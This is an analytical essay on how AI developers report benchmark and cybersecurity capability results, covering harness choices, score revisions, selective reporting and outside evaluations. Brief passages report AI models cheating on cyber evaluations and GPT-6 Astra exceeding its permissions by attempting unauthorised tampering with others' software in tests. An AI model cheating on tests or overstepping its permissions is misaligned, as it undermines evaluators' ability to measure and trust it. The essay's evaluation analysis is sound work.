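OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet would not allow harnesses built for the benchmark but would allow general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but found this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

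ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the features that the company designed for managing long tasks, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
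|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, so more computing doesn't explain the improvement.

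These percentages compare the number of moves a model needs with a human baseline, and aren't the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average person in ARC Prize's tests would have scored 48%. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 62.7% shows how well Astra plays when it uses the same plain interface as every other model and can remember only what it writes in notes. That makes it the better figure for comparing models from different companies, or for predicting how Astra would do in software that discards its reasoning. The 99.9% shows how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI trained it to use and offers to customers, so it is the better figure for judging what people can already do with the model.

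A common interface can be unfair to some models. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so the standard harness takes away something they rely on. A test that made every drone use the same radio would be similarly unfair to fibre-optic drones. But ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness, since it thinks a truly general AI should cope with the games under those conditions.

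I would be surprised if the adapter contained hidden help with the puzzles.

 
OpenAI describes the two settings as general ones that don't target the benchmark, and any developer can turn them on.

The comparison with older models was the misleading part. OpenAI's results table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A footnote mentioned Astra's harness, but not that Sol's score came from a different one. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated both scores without mentioning the different harnesses.

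| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra gained 55 points over Sol when both used the standard harness, and about 62 when both used the better one. The second comparison is rougher, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and the other three scores from a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. OpenAI's table implied a gain of 92 points. The improvement was very large by any of these measures, and dismissing it because of the harness would have been a bigger mistake than believing the table.

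ARC Prize's own list of scores, *Results*, has a similar problem. It gives a single figure for each model without naming the harness, and shows GPT-6 at 99.95% above GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. By November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97%, so the benchmark no longer distinguished them well. ARC Prize never treated a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

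### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI says in its post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". For ARC-AGI-3, that meant taking the best of the six adapter results. According to Forlini, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, while the published post gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high effort, so OpenAI may have just switched rows.

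The difference is too small to matter much here. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run and not to average several, so nobody can tell from the table whether high effort is really better than maximum effort. (The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which every Astra run exceeded.)

Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five other metrics had changed within hours of publication. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The reported score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and returned to 87.8% in a later version of the post.

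The published mathematics percentages are all multiples of 1/41, so the set probably has 41 problems. If so, Fable's score went from 36 problems to 32, then 34, then back to 36, while Astra solved 40. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable did, the two models differed on only four problems, and all four would favour Astra by chance about 6% of the time if the models were equally good. Astra's lead of ten percentage points therefore falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, before any correction for selection.

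OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that the changes were corrections. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get a higher score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that Astra's system card omits the number of questions in the hallucination test.

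The record doesn't show which explanation is right. Several changes temporarily made Astra look better, but OpenAI reversed the largest ones and also raised two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes and suggested that companies explain what they changed whenever they revise a score. Readers could then tell whether a company had corrected a mistake or searched for a better result.

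### Which benchmarks make the announcement

A company can report every score accurately, with one attempt and a sensible harness, and still give a false impression by leaving out the benchmarks its model did badly on. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests and each comes out ahead on ten. If each company announces only the ten tests its model won, both models will look clearly better than the other. If the gaps between their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, each company will show an average lead of about 4 points.

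*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded which benchmarks 11 companies and research groups highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 different benchmarks it found, 63% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 39% appeared in just one release. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, appeared often enough for readers to compare many models.

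This makes it hard for readers to compare announcements, but it doesn't prove that developers hid bad results. A model for making images needs different tests from one for writing code, and old benchmarks no longer distinguish between models once every model scores close to 100%. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, where a company may report less flattering scores than in its announcements. To measure the selection directly, they would need to know which tests each company ran but didn't announce.

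OpenAI's post for Astra includes benchmarks where a competitor did better, which is some evidence against the most cynical view, that companies publish only their wins. Of the 27 rows with a score for at least one other company's model, Astra leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

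But 21 wins out of 27 is still a poor guide to which model is better overall, because OpenAI chose which benchmarks to list. One of the five losses, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is more informative than most of the wins because the index combines a range of benchmarks and uses the same ones for every model. Astra scored 61.2 on it, barely above Sol's 60.9 and well below Fable 5.1's 65.7. TNW reports that Astra improved on some parts of the index and got worse on others, including banking support and scientific programming.

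The index also reflects choices about which benchmarks to include, and Astra's mathematics scores are more useful to someone who needs a model for mathematics than an average that includes banking. The index's advantage is that OpenAI didn't make those choices. A buyer can get the same protection against a company's selection by writing down the relevant benchmarks before looking at any company's announcement.

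### Do published scores hold up when outsiders repeat them?

If companies regularly inflated their scores, outsiders who ran the same tests should get lower ones. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond by testing one leading model from each of eight developers. None of its eight scores differed significantly from the score the developer had published.

The size of the gap that each comparison could have detected follows from Epoch's standard errors. At the usual 5% level, a published score has to be about two standard errors away from Epoch's result to count as different:

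| Model | Published | Epoch AI's result | Gap in points | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
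| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

A company could therefore have added three points to any of these scores without Epoch's test flagging it. The results are more informative together. Mistral didn't publish its own score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. The other seven scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. If the errors are independent, those seven were probably between 1 point too low and 3 points too high on average. Six of the seven were above Epoch's, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The scores may be slightly inflated, but these companies weren't routinely adding five or ten points.

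An older case shows that larger gaps occur. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite outside researchers who in 2023 measured a Gemini model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, at 65.2%. Google had reported 71.8%. With so many questions, chance in which ones were included can't explain a gap of nearly seven points. The outside researchers must have used different prompts or settings from Google's, or perhaps a different version of the model.

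Epoch's reruns could detect a false number, a favourable harness that outsiders didn't have, or a score from a better model than the one on sale. They would mostly miss the best-of-27 problem. If a company picks the variant that best suits the GPQA questions and then releases it, that variant will also do well when Epoch asks it the same questions. So would a model that had seen the answers in training. A rerun of one benchmark also can't show whether a company left out others.

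*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate one number for each model's capability, C, and one for each benchmark's difficulty, D. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% and α controls how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

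These predictions make it possible to look for scores that are suspiciously high given what else is known about a model. Ho and colleagues found that the predictions work well on most benchmarks and took the exceptions as weak evidence that companies specialise. The work isn't fully independent of the industry, because Google DeepMind funded it and employs two of the researchers, but the code is public.

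This is more reassuring about large distortions than small ones. If companies had added a lot to their scores on a few benchmarks, those scores should stand out from the predictions. A bias of two or three points would be much harder to see, because the predictions explain on average only about 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

Leaving out bad results would be even harder to detect. The 179 models and 38 benchmarks could have produced 6,802 scores, but the data include only 19% of them, or about seven per model. If a company publishes only the scores from tests that suit its model, the estimate of the model's capability will rise with those scores, so none of the scores will look unusual.

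A company can also appear to be cherry-picking scores when its models are better at some tasks than others. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Anthropic would have good reason to announce the coding score even if it had nothing to hide, and that score would be the right one for a programmer choosing a model.

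## Judging a company's own account of what its model can do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described "a leap" in the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix important software before other companies built similar models. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

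Everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic chose to publish. That was a lot, including a 244-page system card, the company's first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But most readers couldn't run the model to check any of it.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic's claim covers both finding flaws, which are mistakes in a program that could let an attacker do harm, and exploiting them, which means building working attacks that use those mistakes. An attacker needs both abilities, and a model could easily be much better at one than the other.

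Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They described a few that maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times.

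The maintainers fixed the flaws, which is strong evidence that the model can find real ones. For OpenBSD, we also know the number of attempts. Anthropic ran the model on the code about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000, and got several dozen other findings as well. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If there were 40 findings in all, the average cost was about $500 each.

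On exploitation, the most useful evidence compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The last two rows come from Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, which Anthropic published in May:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Full control of a program, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |
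| ExploitBench: flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: successful exploits, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |

Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts at the Firefox flaws. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many Mythos Preview made, so we can't calculate its success rate. But a difference in the number of attempts could hardly explain a gap of 2 to 181.

The conditions were easier than in a real attack. According to a footnote, the Firefox target lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do after breaking in. ExploitGym ran with some protections switched off. On ExploitBench, a flaw counted if any of up to six attempts succeeded. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had also written browser exploits that got past the full protections, but those were among the results the company withheld.

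### What Anthropic withheld

Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by the time of the announcement. Anthropic wouldn't describe the rest because attackers could have used the details, which is a better reason for silence than most companies have. It could therefore choose its examples only from the flaws that maintainers had already patched. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that flaws that are harder to patch were probably also harder to find. If so, the published examples understate what the model can do.

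Anthropic offered two partial substitutes for the missing evidence. For one, it hired security experts to check 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. With 198 reports, chance could have moved that figure by only four or five percentage points. The choice of reports matters more, because Anthropic sent the experts the most severe findings rather than a random sample. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the full set contains more than a thousand critical flaws "if these results hold consistently", but the remaining reports may be less reliable.

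The other substitute was a list of 15 cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same code. Publishing the hashes committed Anthropic to particular reports and exploits without revealing them. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the affected company or project about the flaw.

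The hashes don't show what the documents contain, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty. Anthropic also picked 15 documents to represent thousands of findings. But the hashes make later silence much more informative. Grossman's argument about sellers who hide bad news requires buyers to know that the information exists. Here they do, and anyone could notice if Anthropic failed to publish a document on time. Wiblin takes the commitments as a sign of confidence, which seems reasonable.

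### What the critics said

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, mainly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe followed. The start-up AISLE reported that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is presumably easier when someone has worked out where to look, so this doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws on their own.

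There was exaggeration on the other side too, some of it from people interpreting Anthropic's claims. In April, Wiblin described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", but he later withdrew the line. He had reasoned that the model could find serious flaws in every major browser and operating system, and that top state hacking groups with similar abilities can break into almost any ordinary device. But breaking into a well-protected device usually takes several flaws that work together, and Anthropic hadn't published enough to show that Mythos Preview could do this on every major system. Wiblin also pointed out that only the best state groups have ever broken into iPhones remotely.

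He still thought AI had become a very big problem for computer security. He argued that if GPT-5.5 really was as good as Mythos Preview, people should worry more, because the ability was spreading faster. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an equally capable second model makes the first harmless, but it doesn't help decide whether Anthropic's word "leap" was accurate.

### Epoch AI's review

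The most careful attempt to answer that question is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combines about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. It then fits a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025 and measures how far above that line Mythos Preview scored.

The model was estimated to be about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. At the old pace, somebody would have released a model this good in about November 2026, or perhaps anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

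The index is less independent than it looks. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four benchmarks, and Anthropic ran the model itself on three of them: ExploitBench, ExploitGym and its own SCONE-bench, which covers flaws in cryptocurrency contracts. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the fourth. Inflated results are less likely than this suggests, because ExploitBench scores exploits automatically and its academic developers checked the transcripts. The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts, from one to 16. Still, the evidence for a large improvement in exploitation is strong, because the gaps are so large on tests that outsiders designed.

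Epoch AI couldn't reach a firm conclusion about models' ability to find flaws. The best models scored close to the maximum on every public benchmark Epoch knew of for this ability, so it looked at how many flaws companies reported. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of high-severity and critical flaws were about 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times that level in May.

The 3.6-fold rise in flaws found coincides almost exactly with the release of Mythos Preview, but spending on the search rose at the same time. Spending 3.6 times as much on an equally good model could produce the same rise, if the extra spending was as productive as the original budget. So could doubling the spending on a model that found 1.8 times as many flaws per dollar. Epoch AI had no spending figures that would distinguish between these explanations.

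The evidence from Firefox is slightly clearer. By Wiblin's rough count, its developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they were using Opus 4.6 and a new harness. In April they fixed 423. The older model and better tools had already more than doubled the rate before Mythos Preview, or the extra effort that came with it, increased it more than sixfold.

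The counterexample is curl, a data-transfer program whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the AI tools that had scanned the code before. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything that Mythos Preview would have found. That may be right for curl, but there may also have been very few flaws left for any tool to find. The result could be different in code that nobody has scanned.

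A fair test would give two models the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws each one found. Anthropic's test of open-source programs comes fairly close, since it ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 minor crashes, and Mythos Preview produced 595, a little over twice as many. Crashes aren't quite the same as flaws, and a run of one model may cost more than a run of the other. But if the figures are roughly right, the improvement in finding flaws was closer to a doubling than to the 90-fold increase in Firefox exploits.

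Epoch AI also thinks Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at judging how severe a flaw was, and that it raised fewer false alarms. This could matter a lot, because maintainers have to check every report. Anthropic was right about a leap in exploiting flaws, but it had much weaker public evidence for a leap in finding them.

### Two models with one name

Part of the dispute over GPT-5.5 came from confusion between versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, of which there were at least two. The early one was an internal checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training had finished. The later one, which Epoch AI calls the April version, was much stronger and was the one the Glasswing partners received. Some of the first published test results came from the early version, whose hacking ability really was very close to that of GPT-5.5.

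The sceptics had therefore read their numbers correctly but applied them to the wrong model. The published scores were for a weaker model than the one Anthropic had given its partners, whereas Google's duck film had shown a stronger model than the one people could use.

Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, and the gap showed only when researchers released ExploitBench and ExploitGym in the following weeks. By September these were becoming too easy as well, and SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

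Wiblin had guessed, for another reason, that GPT-5.5 was the weaker model. Anthropic was reporting serious new flaws "all over the place" and OpenAI wasn't, even though such reports would have been good marketing for OpenAI. This was weak evidence because OpenAI might not have looked for flaws, but Epoch AI's results later gave the guess some support.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested these models before most outsiders could. Its most realistic tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment.

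AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, none of which any model could do before April 2025. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version completed the range in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

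| Published | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not tested |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | not tested |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not tested |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | no result given | no result given | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | no result given | no result given | 11 of 11 |
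| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | no result given | no result given | 12 of 12 |

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the figure of three in ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank similar models. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been equally good at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would still have come out at least this far ahead by chance about 19% of the time. The scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym are much better evidence of how they differ.

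In April, AISI concluded that it couldn't tell from its tests whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The simulated networks had no security staff and lacked the defensive software that many companies use. The testers also gave the model access to the network at the start and didn't penalise it for setting off alarms.

Help Net Security's news report *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* turned this into a negative finding. It stated that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI hadn't tested it on any. People made the opposite mistake about the TB2 when they assumed that a drone that had beaten old air defences would beat modern ones.

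AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The earlier ranges each had a weak path for the model to discover, but AISI put none into Zero Energy and followed many of the practices it recommends to real companies.

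AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy every time. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty about its success rate. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12, so the true rate is probably at least 78% under the same conditions.

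The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time of the fastest of 12 runs, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is still very cheap, but the headline makes the model look about three times as fast as it usually was.

These conditions still favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The results don't show how often a criminal using the public version could break into a real company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the test is good evidence of rapid progress. AISI hasn't yet published a Zero Energy result for a model from another company, so readers can't use the test to rank Anthropic and OpenAI.

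The security company Irregular found a less uniform improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on attacks against real software and hardware was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Real attacks are the hardest evidence to interpret. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the attackers were using known weaknesses, often with cheap open models, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Neither report is much evidence of what Mythos Preview can do, because few attackers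 could have used it in the spring, and a careful break-in may stay hidden for months.

### Reports that make a model look weaker

Companies can also underestimate their own models, usually because they put too little effort into bringing out a model's best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. A tester might leave out a tool the model needs, stop a run too early, or mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Real users would fix such problems, so the low score is a poor guide to what they could do with the model.

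Several cases came to light by 2025:

| Test | Company's first score | Later or outside score |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
| A set of cyber tests on a Meta model | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) |
| An AI research test on a Google DeepMind model | about 0.15 | about 0.72 (Google DeepMind, with several attempts) |

On the same research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's and METR's scores for the older model therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. METR had published its score first, and Anthropic cautioned that the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's numbers would have thought that both models were much worse at AI research than the older one had already proved to be.

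Meta treated its model's low scores as evidence that the model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities. That conclusion was probably correct, but the scores didn't support it, and the same method could have missed a dangerous model.

Companies also reported strong results without explaining why they considered the systems safe. One of OpenAI's systems solved 70% of professional-level hacking exercises in 2025. OpenAI still judged that it didn't succeed often enough to be a serious risk, but never said what score would have changed that judgment.

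Newer system cards are better in some respects. OpenAI reports pass@12 for its professional-level hacking exercises and pass@16 for its cyber ranges, which suits a danger assessment because an attacker can try again. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported results from a cyber benchmark that Irregular built, and Irregular told Epoch AI that the scores were comparable between companies. Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs, Opus 4.8 completed 17%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero.

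OpenAI has also become clearer about its threshold. In August 2026 it wrote that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in the coming Astra model. It calls a model Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The word "many" is vague, but the reasoning is sounder than it was in 2025, because the company now has to act when it can't rule out the danger, instead of waiting for proof.

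Even a well-reported test may not draw out everything a model can do. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt at The Last Ones, and its performance was still improving at that limit, so AISI's results are also minimums. AISI later found that raising such limits changed both the scores and how fast AI seemed to be improving.

Even the estimated rate of improvement depends on such choices. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it had revised this to 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that projection too.

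Scores can also be too high when a model cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The scoring rules can matter a lot too. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the hidden proof of success on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it didn't use the flaw that the test was about, so counting only the intended flaw gives 157. For a benchmark of exploitation skill, 157 is the better number, but 226 matters more to someone worried about attacks, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

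### Models that stay inside the company

Even the most complete system card describes only a model that the company has chosen to write about, and the company's best model may be a different one. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before it was announced. OpenAI's mathematical results in October came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed Astra after it reached a critical level in safety tests. Astra launched in September, so for at least a month the public record described a weaker model than the best one OpenAI had.

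Outsiders can make a rough correction for such a delay. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a company that is two months ahead of its public releases should have a model that can handle tasks about a third longer. The correction would have been too small for Mythos Preview, which was seven months ahead of the trend when Anthropic announced it. It still gives a better estimate than assuming the newest public model is the best one that exists.

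Rivals provide another clue, because when one company releases a model with a new ability, others often have something similar in development. Only weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI described GPT-5.5 as being at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 before the Mythos announcement.

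### Capable and safe at the same time

A company wants customers and investors to think its model is powerful, and regulators and the public to think it is safe. Careful preparation and repeated attempts can raise a model's score, and the company has reason to use them for results in a launch post. It has less reason to use them on a test for dangerous abilities, where a high score may oblige it to delay the model or add safeguards.

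Anthropic's April announcement served both aims. Calling Mythos Preview dangerous also advertised how good it was, and restricting access made the company look responsible. That doesn't make the claim false. Giving up general sales of its best model cost Anthropic money, which makes the claim more believable than an ordinary boast. But Anthropic also gained valuable free publicity, and in June it released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, that Epoch AI considers modestly better. The ExploitGym and AISI results are stronger evidence for the claim than the lost sales are.

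OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical, and announced that the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made eight attempts would have a roughly even chance of at least one success. Reporting the rate per attempt therefore makes the safeguard look stronger than it would be against a persistent attacker.

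OpenAI also praised Astra for "respecting task boundaries". Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts this with independent tests in which the model exceeded its permissions. In September 2026, AISI found that Astra tried to tamper with other people's software without authorisation more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI and AISI tested different situations. A reader who saw only the launch announcement could not have known about the disagreement.

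### Outside tests, resident evaluators and reporting rules

The three main ways to reduce a company's control over the evidence are to have outsiders rerun tests on its model, to have evaluators work inside the company, and to set rules for what it must report. Each leaves the company with a different kind of control.

| Remedy | Who picks the tests | Who can redact | What the company can still select |
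|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reruns of a released model | The outsiders | Nobody at the company | Which models it releases, and what its safeguards block |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Probably METR, given its broad access | Anthropic, narrowly | Which evaluator gets this access |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | The assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessors, the scope and partly the timing |
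| Reporting standards | The company, apart from any required tests | The company, within the rules | Unrequired results, and how hard it tries |

Outside reruns are the most independent check, but they come after the release and don't cover internal models. They are also becoming harder in cybersecurity. Axios reports that leading models refuse requests from many legitimate security researchers, so an outsider who tests the public version may measure the model's safeguards instead of its ability. AISI avoids this by testing models with safeguards off, sometimes before release. It needs the companies' help to do this, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

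AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and OpenAI launched it about a week later, but AISI did not publish its results until 1 December. For roughly two weeks, customers could buy the model without access to the most important outside evidence about its hacking ability.

Resident evaluators can see much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

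OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using four organisations helps because one may notice what another misses. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks stronger in another way, because an agreed scope can exclude awkward questions in advance.

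A bank can't choose its examiner or end the inspection. None of these evaluators seem to have comparable power, and METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a criticism without being asked. Publishing the terms of access helps, since readers would then notice if a company narrowed them after a critical report.

Reporting standards are the cheapest remedy and cover the most companies. AISI published its view of technical best practice for AI developers in October 2026, and an international network of government institutes has been working on shared methods for evaluation. The disputes over Mythos Preview and the low scores of 2025 suggest some basic requirements for a system card:

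- the exact version of the model behind each result;
- the number of attempts, the budget and the harness;
- the protections and safeguards that were switched off;
- the result that would have changed the company's conclusion;
- any higher score that outsiders have obtained on the same test.

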